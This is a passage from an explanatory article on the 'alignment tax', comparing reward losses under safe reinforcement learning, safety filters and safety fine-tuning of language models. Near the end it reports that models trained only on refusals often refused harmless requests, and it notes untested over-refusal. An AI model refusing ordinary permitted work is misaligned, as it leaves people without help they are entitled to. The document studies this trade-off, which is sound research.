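The average loss is 33% with the plain method and 17% with PID control. The PID agents also had slightly lower costs on all six tasks, so they did not gain their extra reward by taking more risks. In the cave, even a fixed deduction for damage did better than either method, with a loss of 2% and almost no damage, so the 40% loss there was nearly all due to the algorithm.

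Even the PID results probably fall well short of what the budgets allow. On the weapons task, a human player scored 18.60, almost twice PPO's score without any cost limit, and did so at a lower cost than the PID agent. The comparison isn't exact because the player had more controls than the agents, but the player also used strategies that no agent discovered, such as throwing away heavy weapons far from the delivery zone. The order of training can also affect results. On the hardest level of the medicine task, a PID agent that divided its 300 million steps equally among the three levels scored 18.82, while one that trained only on the hardest level scored 6.65, and both stayed within budget.

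*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison on simulated robots, with eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. It used 500 million training steps, ten repeats from different random starting points and a cost budget of 25 per episode. The next table gives the loss at the easiest level for PPO-Lagrangian and for whichever constrained method earned the most reward with a cost below 25.

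| Task | PPO reward | PPO cost | Loss with PPO-Lagrangian | Smallest loss within budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 36.6 | 100 | 6% | 6% (PPO-Lagrangian) |
| Point Circle | 127.0 | 45 | 29% | 10% (CRPO) |
| Point Push | 64.5 | 228 | 59% | 0% (FOCOPS) |
| Reacher Reach | 205.9 | 85 | 51% | 14% (PPO-Sauté) |
| Spider Lift | 16.8 | 60 | 8% | 1% (P3O) |
| Humanoid Velocity | 5,376 | 1,153 | 55% | 55% (PPO-Lagrangian) |
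| Walker Pathway | 8,262 | 15 | −9% | −11% (P3O) |
| Humanoid Height | 5,230 | 20 | 47% | 7% (PPO-Sauté) |

CRPO increases reward when the agent is within its cost limit and reduces cost when it is over. FOCOPS limits each update with a trust region, P3O raises its penalty while the agent is over the limit, and PPO-Sauté adds the remaining cost allowance to the agent's observations. On Point Circle, PPO-Lagrangian finished with a cost of 25.3, just over the limit.

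In Point Push, a robot pushes a block to a goal through an area with hazards. PPO-Lagrangian earned 59% less reward than PPO, while FOCOPS earned almost as much as PPO and reduced the cost from 228 to 24. Tomilin and colleagues then lowered PPO-Lagrangian's clip range, a general training setting unrelated to safety that limits how much each update can change the policy. Lowering it from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the reward from 25 to 81, and the cost stayed just under 25. The new score would be an alignment bonus of 26%, but the tuning tests did not include unconstrained PPO, which might have improved just as much.

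The last column looks somewhat better than it should because the best of seven methods was picked after seeing the scores, and part of any winning score is luck. With ten repeats, the margin of error was about 5% on Point Goal and Point Circle but about 30% on Point Push, Spider Lift and Walker Pathway, so the 11% bonus on Walker Pathway could be noise. On Reacher Reach, three repeats of PPO-Lagrangian with the same settings averaged 57, compared with 100 in the main results. Using that lower average would raise the loss from 51% to 72%.

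Milosevic and colleagues found a similar gap between methods when they compared ten constrained methods on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. On the task of running with a four-legged robot, their own trust-region method got a reward of 3,099 at a cost of 18.8. PCPO, a variant of CPO that corrects each update to bring it back within budget, got 45% less reward (1,710) at nearly the same cost (17.7).

### Tasks where PPO was already within budget

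Unconstrained PPO finished below the budget of 25 on two CRAX tasks. In Humanoid Height, a humanoid moves forward under a low ceiling, and in Walker Pathway, a two-legged robot has to step around hazards. On these tasks, the agent could meet the budget without giving up any of PPO's reward, so a good constrained method should have matched PPO.

Several constrained algorithms earned far less reward than PPO. On Humanoid Height, PPO-Lagrangian earned 47% less, with a cost of only 6.4, so most of its cost budget went unused. On Walker Pathway, PPO-Lagrangian did slightly better than PPO, but its PID version earned 44% less than PPO and FOCOPS earned 89% less. FOCOPS had been the best method on Point Push, so a developer can't avoid these losses by choosing one algorithm for every task.

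It is surprising that PPO-Lagrangian lost any performance on Humanoid Height, because its penalty weight starts at zero and the average cost never exceeded the budget during training. One possible explanation is that the CRAX version of the algorithm adjusts the weight using a per-step limit, equal to the budget divided by the full episode length. A humanoid that falls early can exceed this limit even though its total cost is below 25, and the penalty would then rise unnecessarily.

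A stronger unconstrained learner might still have to give up some reward to stay within budget. When Tomilin and colleagues trained soft actor-critic (SAC), another standard algorithm, on Humanoid Height, it went over budget, whereas PPO had not. But PPO earned a reward of 5,230 within budget, so at least 47% of that reward was lost because of the algorithm rather than the constraint.

### Learning speed

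The benchmarks provide much less evidence about the sample ratio than about final performance. For CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues measured how early each method learned by averaging its reward over all of training and dividing by the best final reward of any constrained method. P3O scored 0.59, PPO-Lagrangian 0.51 and PID-Lagrangian 0.48. P3O also exceeded the budget most during training on seven of the eight tasks, so it learned faster partly by being less safe. Tomilin and colleagues give no such score for PPO, the unconstrained baseline, so a sample ratio against it can't be calculated.

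The final scores allow only a rough bound on the sample ratio for one task, Point Push. PPO-Lagrangian with the smaller clip range reached 81 within 300 million steps, while PPO scored 64.5 at the end of 500 million. Unless PPO briefly reached 81 earlier in training, the ratio at that score is below 0.6, though this again compares a tuned learner with an untuned one. On Humanoid Velocity, PPO-Lagrangian finished so far below PPO that it would probably never reach PPO's final score, which would make the ratio at that score infinite.

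*Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides more direct evidence by comparing a constrained learner with unconstrained SAC on several robot tasks. The constrained learner generally learned as fast or faster and reached similar final performance. SAC earned more reward when flying a quadrotor and in one version of air hockey, but only by breaking the constraints. On a harder air hockey task, SAC could not learn without information about the constraints. A constraint can therefore speed up learning if it specifies which parts of the environment to avoid. An agent with only a cost signal has to discover those parts through accidents.

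Small differences in sample ratio mean little when the results come from different software. PPO-Lagrangian levelled off after about 1.0 million steps on the CRAX version of a running task and after about 1.9 million on the nearly identical Safety-Gymnasium version. The length of training can also affect the final loss. In *SB-TRPO* (2025), a new constrained method kept improving in both reward and safety when training ran 125% longer, while older methods levelled off.

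### Tighter budgets

Tomilin and colleagues also trained PPO-Lagrangian on CRAX with budgets of 15, 25 and 35. Cutting the budget from 25 to 15 lowered reward much more than raising it from 25 to 35 increased reward. This would be expected if the shadow price rises as the budget tightens, although PPO-Lagrangian may also learn less well when the budget is tighter. Tighter budgets also lowered reward in HASARD, and on some tasks the change in reward was out of proportion to the change in budget.

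Reward fell much further in the HASARD tests with a safety budget of zero, where any violation ended the episode or wiped out the agent's progress. PPO-Lagrangian earned a reward of 0.01 on both the weapons task and the medicine task, compared with 13.97 and 18.09 for PPO. The agent could not explore without being punished, so it learned to do almost nothing.

The cave was an exception. PPO-Lagrangian learned to climb all the way down and earned a reward of 194, while PPO kept jumping and earned only 38 because its first fall ended the episode. A constraint can produce an alignment bonus when accidents also stop the agent from finishing its task. Many real accidents do this, since a robot that breaks itself can't keep working.

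### What an average loss measures

Across the eight CRAX tasks in the table, the average loss is 31% with PPO-Lagrangian and 10% with the best method for each task. Excluding Humanoid Velocity lowers the 10% average to 4%. That task rewards an agent for running but penalizes it for running too fast, so no algorithm could avoid a large loss on it. The average depends heavily on whether the benchmark includes such a task.

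The benchmarks' designers intended reward and safety to conflict. Tomilin and colleagues write that high reward in CRAX typically brings more cost, so staying safe means giving up some reward. HASARD's budgets are likewise meant to be a substantial challenge. This makes sense for comparing algorithms, because a task on which safety requires no loss of reward can't reveal which method handles the conflict best. But it also means that the average loss is little evidence of how often safety would reduce performance outside the benchmark.

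Difficulty can change the loss of reward as much as the choice of task. In Spider Lift, a six-legged robot has to walk while keeping certain feet off the ground. P3O earned 1% less reward than PPO with two restricted feet, 20% less with three, and 99% less with four. The last result could mean either that the robot can't walk on its two remaining legs or that P3O didn't learn a way to do it.

Safety constraints don't always reduce reward more on harder levels. At the second level of Point Goal, which adds solid obstacles, FOCOPS earned a reward of 73 within the cost limit, while PPO earned 30 at nearly four times that limit. Learning to avoid hazards may have helped the robot navigate around the obstacles. PPO-Lagrangian earned only 17 on the same task, so under the same cost limit, reward was 144% higher than PPO's with FOCOPS and 44% lower with PPO-Lagrangian.

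## Experiments that keep a safety filter on during training

The constrained algorithms in the benchmarks learned about hazards mostly by having accidents. A safety filter can prevent many of these accidents. The theorem about perfect filters doesn't cover how fast an agent learns while using one or how well imperfect filters work. Experiments suggest that filtered agents usually need fewer training steps, although each step can take several times as much computation.

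### How a filter changes an action

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts filters into three types. A replacement filter swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, chosen at random or by a backup controller that might brake, for example. A projection filter substitutes the safe action closest to the one the agent proposed. A masking filter removes the unsafe options before the agent chooses. If an agent would pick three actions with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first is unsafe, masking raises the other two to 0.6 and 0.4.

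The type of filter affects which actions the agent gets to try. Suppose a robot can steer anywhere from −1 to 1, only −0.4 to 0.4 is safe, and an untrained agent picks at random. Projection moves every unsafe pick to the nearest edge of the safe range, so the robot steers at exactly −0.4 or 0.4 60% of the time. Random replacement spreads the unsafe picks evenly over the safe range. Masking shrinks the agent's whole range to the safe range, so a pick of 0.5 becomes 0.2. Krasowski and colleagues found that projection often caused trouble at the next step, because a robot at the edge of what is safe has few safe actions left.

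A predictive filter is a projection filter that simulates ahead. At every step it searches for a plan of H actions whose first action is as close as possible to the proposal:

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}} \lVert a_0 - a_{\text{proposed}} \rVert^2$$

Every state in the plan must stay within the safety limits, even if the filter's model of the robot is wrong by a specified amount. The last state must be one from which a known controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely. The robot carries out only the first action, and the filter then plans again.

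Suppose a cart moves towards a wall at 2 metres per second, can brake at up to 2 metres per second squared, and chooses an action every tenth of a second. It needs 1 metre to stop. At 1.3 metres from the wall, keeping its speed for one more step leaves it 1.1 metres away, so the filter allows the action. At 1.1 metres, keeping its speed would leave 0.9 metres, so the filter makes the cart brake at about half force, the smallest change that still lets it stop in time.

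### Which type learns best

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three types on balancing a pendulum and on stabilising a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. They used five learning algorithms and trained each version ten times. No filtered agent broke a safety limit. The filtered agents earned more reward than the unfiltered agents early in training and converged at least as fast. One likely reason is that they had fewer actions to search through. However, an unfiltered agent can learn more about its environment by trying unsafe actions.

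Random replacement did best on average, but the ranking changed with the algorithm. The table gives scores from quadrotor flights after training, and scores closer to zero are better. TD3 is an algorithm for continuous actions that, like SAC, can learn from old experience.

| Algorithm | No filter | Random replacement | Projection | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.86 | −0.39 | −0.31 | −0.43 |
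| PPO, discrete actions | −0.11 | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| TD3 | −0.90 | −0.19 | −0.25 | −0.16 |

In the first and third rows, the unfiltered agents had violation rates of about 95%, so the filtered agents' much better results are weak evidence about how much a filter would hinder a competent agent. PPO with discrete actions is more informative because it learned to fly safely without a filter. All three filters lowered its score.

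That loss depended partly on how training handled the filter's corrections. The random-replacement agent matched the unfiltered score of −0.11 when it also lost points for each correction, and by the end of training it needed almost no corrections. Another version, which recorded the filter's action as if the agent had chosen it, scored −0.42, and the filter was still correcting 82% of its actions in the test flights. PPO assumes that its training data come from its current policy, so training on the filter's actions can distort its updates.

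### Fewer training steps, but slower ones

*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) was an early study that measured both the steps saved and the time per step. A simulated quadrotor drone had five seconds to fly a figure-eight, and earned up to 1 point at each of 250 steps for staying close to the path. The permitted area was 5% smaller than the figure-eight, so the drone couldn't follow the path exactly without leaving that area. It also had to stay within limits on speed and tilt.

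The researchers trained the drone's controller with PPO and made three changes to the training. They passed every action through a predictive filter that looked 20 steps (0.4 seconds) ahead, reduced the reward in proportion to the squared size of each correction, and began each episode only from a state for which the filter could find a safe plan. They trained every combination of these changes five times and tested each from 100 safe starting points. Using all three changes gave the highest return. CPO, one of the benchmark algorithms, failed to converge on this task.

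With the filter on, training reached a return of 200 in 40% of the steps that ordinary PPO needed. The filtered learner broke a limit in 0.22% of its training steps, compared with 82.8% for ordinary PPO. Deducting points for violations reduced the ordinary learner's figure only to 67.0%. The filtered learner still broke limits occasionally because the researchers had softened them slightly so that the filter could always find a plan.

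Each filtered training step took 11.6 milliseconds, and each ordinary step took 2.3, about five times less. The filtered learner therefore needed about twice as much computing time to reach 200:

$$\frac{11.6}{2.3} \times \frac{1}{2.5} \approx 2.0$$

The filter compares less favourably with a learner that loses points for violations. To reach 200, the fastest of these learners needed only 1.8 times as many steps as the fastest filtered learner, but the filtered learner took almost three times as much computing time. At a lower target, 80% of each learner's own final return, filtered learners needed about a tenth as many steps as ordinary PPO, and so about half the computing time.

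Whether a filter shortens training also depends on how long each step takes in the environment. The filter added about 9 milliseconds to each step. If it cuts the number of steps by a factor of 2.5, it saves time whenever an unfiltered step takes longer than about 6 milliseconds. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also used a more detailed simulator that ran the drone's internal software. There, the filter lengthened each step by only 14%, from 14.4 to 16.4 milliseconds, partly because it predicted 10 steps ahead instead of 20 and used a simpler model. On a physical drone that acts 50 times a second, each step lasts 20 milliseconds anyway, so a filter that finishes within that time adds no delay.

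Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues (2025) found a similarly small overhead in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning*, where they trained an agent to plan the path of a simulated car drifting around a bend of changing curvature. Training took 19 hours and 15 minutes with a predictive filter, 15% longer than the 16 hours and 43 minutes it took without one. Some of the extra time may have come from longer episodes, because an episode ended early if the car strayed more than 5 metres from its path.

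The filtered agent improved faster per episode and finished with a mean sideways error 26% smaller than the unfiltered agent's. This alignment bonus is unsurprising because the task rewarded the car for staying near its path and the filter enforced almost the same thing. Early in training, the car still strayed far enough to end some episodes, despite the filter's heavy corrections.

### The same drone with a bonus and a loss

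The drone study reports how each trained controller performed with the filter on and with it off. These returns give different answers about the alignment tax:

| Training method | Return with filter on | Return with filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| PPO with a small deduction for violations | 208.3 | 229.0 |
| PPO with a deduction ten times larger | 210.3 | 222.2 |
| Filtered, moderate deduction for corrections | 214.1 | 31.2 |
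| Filtered, deduction ten times larger | 210.7 | 210.7 |

The best controller trained with the filter on scored 214.1. That is an alignment bonus of 7% over ordinary PPO with a filter added after training (200.2), but a loss of 4% against ordinary PPO that never has a filter (222.1) and 7% against the best unfiltered score in the table (229.0). The bonus shrinks to 2% against the best controller that trained with a deduction and received a filter later. That difference is small next to the spread of about 14 points between test flights and training runs.

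The 7% bonus matters to an engineer who has already decided to fly with a filter and only has to choose whether to turn it on before or after training. A company whose rival flies without a filter faces the 4% loss. Some of that loss is unavoidable, because the filter keeps the drone out of the forbidden 5% of the figure-eight, which the unfiltered drone could cut into.

Adding a filter after training lowered ordinary PPO's return by 10%. The controller kept steering towards the limits and the filter kept correcting it, which made the flight jerky, a problem engineers call chattering. The PPO controller's control inputs changed more than twice as sharply as those of the best controller trained with a filter, which had learned to fly in a way that needed less correction.

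An agent trained with a filter may come to depend on it. When the researchers switched the filter off, the best learner's return fell from 214.1 to 31.2. It hadn't learned from the moderate deduction to stop proposing unsafe actions. Raising the deduction tenfold made the average return the same with or without the filter and lowered the filtered return by only 2%. But without the filter, every controller still broke safety limits, including the one trained with the larger deduction.

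Tests on a real drone gave similar results. The researchers trained the controllers in simulation and then flew each one five times around a figure-eight, where the maximum return was 375. The best filtered learner scored 316.1 and ordinary PPO scored 263.5, both with the filter on. PPO with a large deduction for violations scored 311.7. A simple deduction therefore achieved most of the 20% gain over ordinary PPO, but PPO with the deduction broke limits in 14.3% of its training steps, compared with 6.3% for the filtered learner.

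### A car among walls and pillars

Oh and colleagues, who proved the theorem about perfect filters, also tested approximate filters on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a small two-wheeled car. In Goal, the car must reach a target inside a walled square without touching any of four pillars. In Circle, it earns reward for driving fast along a circle and must not cross the surrounding walls. They trained each method from five random starting points, using SAC for the filtered agents.

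The two filters shared a fallback policy trained to avoid collisions. One used a neural network to estimate whether an action was safe. It allowed some collisions, but fewer than SAC or CPO had without a filter. The other, a rollout filter, simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car could stop without a collision. This filter had no violations on either task, because a stopped car stays safe.

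On Goal, filtered and unfiltered SAC learned at similar speeds and reached similar final returns. On Circle, the agent with the rollout filter learned much faster and earned a significantly higher final return. Oh and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how often exploration leads to danger. In Circle, driving faster earns more reward but makes hitting a wall more likely, so an unfiltered agent wastes much of its experience on crashes. In Goal, the shortest route often passes no obstacle, so a filter has less to prevent. If this is right, filters should speed up learning most on tasks where dangerous behaviour earns more reward. Forbidding danger is also likely to reduce final return most on those tasks.

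However, the unfiltered SAC agent was also constrained, because its episode ended at every violation and it lost all the reward it could have earned afterwards. This works like a large penalty for crashing, and it also cuts short the experience from which the agent learns. The results on Circle therefore show that a good filter can beat a crude penalty, but not how much reward a car could earn if it could cross the walls and keep driving.

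The comparison also leaves out the 2 million steps that trained the fallback policy. Including them would multiply the filtered agent's total by 21 on Goal, where the training budget was 100,000 steps, and by about 14 on Circle, where it was 150,000. Unfiltered SAC converged within 150,000 steps on Circle, so a filter can save at most that many on a similar task, and it would have to be used on at least 14 such tasks to offset the 2 million. The budgets also exclude the steps that the rollout filter simulated, up to 100 for each action it checked.

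These drawbacks matter less if simulation is cheap and real accidents are expensive. A developer could train the filter in a simulator, where crashes do no damage, and then use it to protect a physical robot.

### Filters that learn

More recent methods train the filter and the agent together. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) trained one neural network to correct actions while a second network learned the task with that filter in place. The first test was a simulated point that can only speed up or slow down along a line, a problem simple enough to solve exactly. The best possible safe return was −219.37. PPO with an exact filter scored −219.40, almost exactly what the theorem predicts, and the learned filter scored −220.64. A simplified filter that ignored the limit on acceleration lowered the return much more, to −241.39.

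Zhang and colleagues then tested a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints that had to keep its whole body out of a protected area, such as the space around a person. In one task the robot walked at a requested speed, and in the other it also received a push. They compared FAITH with no filter and with a simpler filter that only adjusted the requested walking speed and direction.

| Method | Walking: safe episodes | Walking: return | Push: safe episodes | Push: return |
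|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% | 123.2 |
| Simple filter, strictest setting | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.52% | 115.5 |
| Simple filter, slightly looser | 99.95% | 2,182 | 83.35% | 116.3 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.45% | 80.0 |

On the walking task, FAITH made nearly every episode safe and reduced the return by 3%, while the simple filter reduced it by at least 10% to reach the same level of safety. Part of FAITH's advantage may come from training with the filter on, because the simple filter corrected a robot that had trained without a filter.

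After a push, FAITH lost 35% of the return. The strictest simple filter lost 6% and was safe almost as often, in 84.52% of episodes compared with FAITH's 85.45%. When necessary, FAITH sacrificed its balance to fall away from the protected area, which lowered its return because the task rewarded it for continuing to walk. In episodes where every method entered the area, FAITH intruded the least on average. Whether this justifies the extra loss of return depends on how much worse a deep intrusion is than a shallow one, which neither the return nor the share of safe episodes measures.

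Zhang and colleagues also isolated the effect of training with the filter on, using a car task much like Circle. The agent that trained behind the filter earned 19.20. An agent that trained without it and received it afterwards earned 8.96, less than half as much, and was slightly less safe. The gap is much larger than the 7% in the drone study. They then froze the trained filter and trained a new agent behind it, which earned 18.46 with no violations. A developer could therefore reuse one filter for several agents with little loss of reward, at least on the same task, instead of training a new filter for each.

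A learned filter needs experience to train on. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) trained the filter inside a learned model of the environment, so the failures it learned from were only simulated. The filter blocked actions that led to failure and actions whose results the model couldn't predict well. As the agent collected more data, the model became reliable in a wider range of situations and the filter became less restrictive. The method doesn't need a filter built in advance, but it does need some existing data to start, and it can't guarantee that no failure will happen.

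Eisele and colleagues tested the method on a cart that balances a pole while moving to a target, and on a simulated two-legged walker. Their agents failed at least 100 times less often during training than agents using established safe-learning methods, and performed at least as well. Reducing failures again requires more computing, because the method retrains both the filter and the agent from scratch each time it updates the model.

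## Experiments on language models with preference training and filtered data

A large language model, unlike a simulated walker, is too expensive to retrain from scratch after every change, so developers usually adjust a finished model instead. The adjustment can overwrite abilities the model already had, so much of the alignment tax on language models is a form of forgetting. Experiments from 2021 and 2022 suggested that large models lose very little this way. Experiments from 2025 found losses ranging from nothing to almost an entire test score, depending mostly on the training method.

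### Small models lost and large models gained

Askell and colleagues tested models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They used a prompt containing 14 invented conversations with a polite assistant, about 4,600 words in all. The prompt made small models worse at coding but improved the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it lowered scores slightly at every size, though the formatting of the question affected scores far more. The prompt made the models' text less toxic, but none of its conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request. The experiment therefore measured how adopting an assistant's manner affects capability, and safeguards may affect it differently.

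Anthropic's next study, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), replaced the prompt with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Crowdworkers produced two separate sets of comparisons. For helpfulness, they asked the model for help with a writing or planning task and picked the better of two answers. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model and picked the worse answer, so that training could discourage it.

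Preference training lowered small models' scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning, a loss that Bai and colleagues call a severe alignment tax. The trained 13-billion and 52-billion-parameter models scored higher than their raw counterparts when a test gave only the question, and about the same when it also gave worked examples. Worked examples show a raw model what kind of answer the test requires, so training had probably made the large models better at understanding a request without adding to what they knew.

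Bai and colleagues concluded that there was little reason to deploy a large model without alignment training. They also warned that studying only small models could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones.

### InstructGPT's losses and two ways to reduce them

OpenAI trained InstructGPT at three sizes, the largest with 175 billion parameters. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that people preferred the largest version's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. On tasks that called for answers based only on the supplied text, InstructGPT added information that wasn't in the text in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also wrote about 25% fewer toxic passages than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful.

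But the model's scores fell on reading comprehension, on choosing sensible endings to everyday scenarios, and on translation from French. The largest loss was on DROP, a test of counting and arithmetic based on a passage. Without worked examples in the prompt, the 175-billion-parameter model's score fell 52%, from 27.5 to 13.1.

OpenAI's repair was to keep practising the old task during the new training. If J(π) is the usual RLHF objective, the modified one is

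$$J(\pi) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\log \pi(x)\right]$$

where x is a passage from the pretraining text, π(x) is the probability the model gives that passage, and γ sets how much this term counts. An update that makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text now loses points, even if it pleases the reward model. The change greatly reduced the losses overall and did not make people like the answers less. On DROP it helped very little, raising the score only to 15.2, which is still 45% below GPT-3.

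Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, looked at the same trade-off in OpenLLaMA, a model with 3 billion parameters. RLHF made it forget a good deal, and the methods that reduced forgetting usually gave up some of the reward that RLHF had gained. The best compromise came from simply averaging the model's weights (its parameters) before and after RLHF:

$$\theta = a\,\theta_{\text{after}} + (1-a)\,\theta_{\text{before}}$$

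A weight that RLHF moved from 2.0 to 2.6 becomes 2.3 when a is 0.5. Averaging needs no further training, so a developer can try many values of a after a single run and choose the one with the best tradeoff between capability lost and reward kept. Lin and colleagues attribute the method's success to layers where old and new tasks use similar features, because averaging there combines two useful versions of those features. Young lists this among several results that the geometric theory would also explain.

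### Training only a small part of the model

More recent experiments isolate the effect of safety training better because they start with models that already follow instructions. One of the clearest, *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), trained three such models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to refuse, using 4,000 jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) paired with safe responses.

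They compared ordinary fine-tuning, which can change every weight, with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so LoRA adjusts only 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. At this rank, LoRA can change the layer's behaviour in at most eight independent directions.

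The next table shows the results of supervised fine-tuning. The mixed version added 12,000 ordinary instructions to the 4,000 jailbreaks.

| Model and training | Successful jailbreaks (%) | Knowledge (MMLU) | Mathematics (MATH-500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before | 40.1 | 70.4 | 71.2 |
| Full, refusals only | 0.1 | 67.2 | 60.4 |
| Full, mixed data | 16.3 | 68.8 | 61.4 |
| LoRA, refusals only | 7.8 | 69.5 | 70.2 |
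| Llama3.1-8B before | 18.3 | 54.5 | 45.8 |
| Full, refusals only | 0.1 | 9.3 | 32.6 |
| Full, mixed data | 15.3 | 63.4 | 42.0 |
| LoRA, refusals only | 0.5 | 53.5 | 45.6 |

Full fine-tuning on refusals stopped almost every jailbreak, but Qwen lost 15% of its mathematics score and Llama lost 29%. LoRA reduced these losses to 1.4% and 0.4%. It let through more jailbreaks than full fine-tuning on the same data, so weaker safety training might explain part of the smaller loss. Weaker safety training can't explain why LoRA did better than the mixed version, which was both less safe and worse at mathematics.

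Llama's knowledge score of 9.3 is well below the score of about 25 that guessing would give on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options. A model that scores this low is mostly failing to pick an option at all. Mou and colleagues read the answers of the models trained only on refusals and found that these models often refused harmless requests, so Llama probably still had the knowledge. Forgetting and over-refusal can produce the same drop in a benchmark score, but a developer would fix them differently.

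LoRA worked less well on the third model, Mistral-7B. It cut successful jailbreaks from 57% to 7%, but the model lost 6% of its knowledge score and 5% of its conversation score.

Mou and colleagues also examined why LoRA does less damage. They compared the input directions that each update affects most with those that matter most to the original weights. The overlap was usually below 0.1 with LoRA and above 0.4 with full fine-tuning. LoRA changed the weights more in most layers but caused less disturbance to the model's internal response to harmless prompts. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) gives a similar explanation for reasoning models.

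Low overlap alone is weak evidence that safety occupies a separate part of the model, since two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions barely overlap. Comparing safety training with training on other subjects is more informative. When Mou and colleagues used LoRA to teach Llama about finance or programming, the updates overlapped more with the original weights than safety updates did, and they lowered general scores more. Refusing may be easier to add to a model than a new field of knowledge.

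Developers usually repeat safety training because people keep finding new jailbreaks. Mou and colleagues simulated this by splitting 15 types of jailbreak into three groups and adding one group per round. Three rounds of LoRA lowered Llama's rate of successful jailbreaks from 18.3% to 1.5% and its knowledge score from 54.5 to 53.7. Three rounds of direct preference optimisation on all the weights left the jailbreak rate at 8.7% and lowered the knowledge score to 44.7. Small losses from a method that looks acceptable after one round can therefore add up over several.

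### Blocking updates that would affect general tasks

LoRA limits how many directions an update can use, but doesn't choose them to protect anything in particular. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, block the harmful directions explicitly. They first run the model on 1,000 ordinary questions about common sense, mathematics and programming, and record the inputs that each layer receives. These inputs form the columns of a matrix K. A layer multiplies its inputs by its weights W, so a change Δ to the weights leaves the layer's response to those inputs exactly as it was if

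$$\Delta K = 0$$

The method, NSPO, removes the part of every safety update that violates this condition, which weakens the safety training without reversing it. Suppose a layer has two inputs and ordinary questions use only the first, so they all look like (1, 0). If the safety reward produces a weight change of (3, 4), the response to an ordinary question shifts by 3. NSPO keeps only (0, 4), which doesn't shift that response. The response to a harmful request that looks like (0.6, 0.8) still shifts by 3.2, compared with 5 for the full update.

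In a real model, ordinary questions use every direction at least slightly, so NSPO has to treat directions whose use falls below a cutoff as unused. The protection is therefore approximate, and it covers only abilities that the 1,000 questions exercise. When Niu and colleagues raised the number of questions from 500 to 2,000, general scores improved and safety got worse, because fewer directions remained for the safety updates.

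They tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3-8B-Instruct. The table compares it on Qwen with two earlier methods that mix general data into safety training:

| Training | Attack success, HarmBench (%) | Attack success, SORRY-Bench (%) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Competition mathematics (MATH) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 13.8 | 41.9 | 81.7 | 74.8 |
| BFPO | 11.3 | 34.3 | 83.9 | 74.6 |
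| W-DOOR | 0.5 | 15.0 | 57.9 | 37.2 |
| NSPO | 0.5 | 19.5 | 82.0 | 75.1 |

W-DOOR and NSPO made the model equally safe on HarmBench, but W-DOOR halved its MATH score and NSPO didn't lower it. As with the constrained robots, a loss can't be necessary for safety if another method reaches similar safety without it. W-DOOR did somewhat better on SORRY-Bench, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap in MATH scores. BFPO preserved mathematics but made the model only a little safer.

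On Llama, NSPO cut the attack success rate on HarmBench from 7.5% to 0.2%. The model lost 2% of its MATH score and 3% of its win rate on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares the helpfulness of answers.

The usual way to prevent forgetting in reinforcement learning is to penalize the model for moving away from its original outputs. Niu and colleagues found that the penalty preserved general scores but made the safety training much less effective. It pulls the model back towards its original answers on every prompt, including the harmful ones. NSPO drops the penalty, which also saves time. A training step on Llama took 85 seconds with NSPO, 108 with the penalty and 81 with neither.

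Yoon and colleagues expected safeguards to do much of their harm on harmless questions that look sensitive, but neither study's general tests consisted of such questions. LoRA and NSPO may have almost eliminated forgetting while still causing some over-refusal that the tests didn't measure.

### Losses that grow with the strength of alignment

A single comparison before and after training can hide how the tax develops along the way. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, built a model whose alignment they could adjust after training. They fine-tuned a copy of the bottom layer on preferences taken from an AI model's ratings of answers, and kept the original layer beside it. For each possible next token, the model computes one score through the original layer and another through the aligned copy, then blends them:

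$$\text{score} = \lambda\,\text{score}_{\text{aligned}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{score}_{\text{original}}$$

A strength λ of 0 gives the original model, 1 gives the aligned one, and 2 exaggerates the difference between them. Suppose the original model gives the correct digit a score of 4 and a wrong digit a score of 3, while the aligned model gives them 3 and 3.5. At a strength of 0.5, the blended scores are 3.5 and 3.25, so the model still writes the correct digit, but at a strength of 1 it writes the wrong one.

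Zhu and colleagues measured mathematical ability with GSM8K and alignment with Arena-Hard, which scores a model by how often a language model judge rates its answers better than reference answers.

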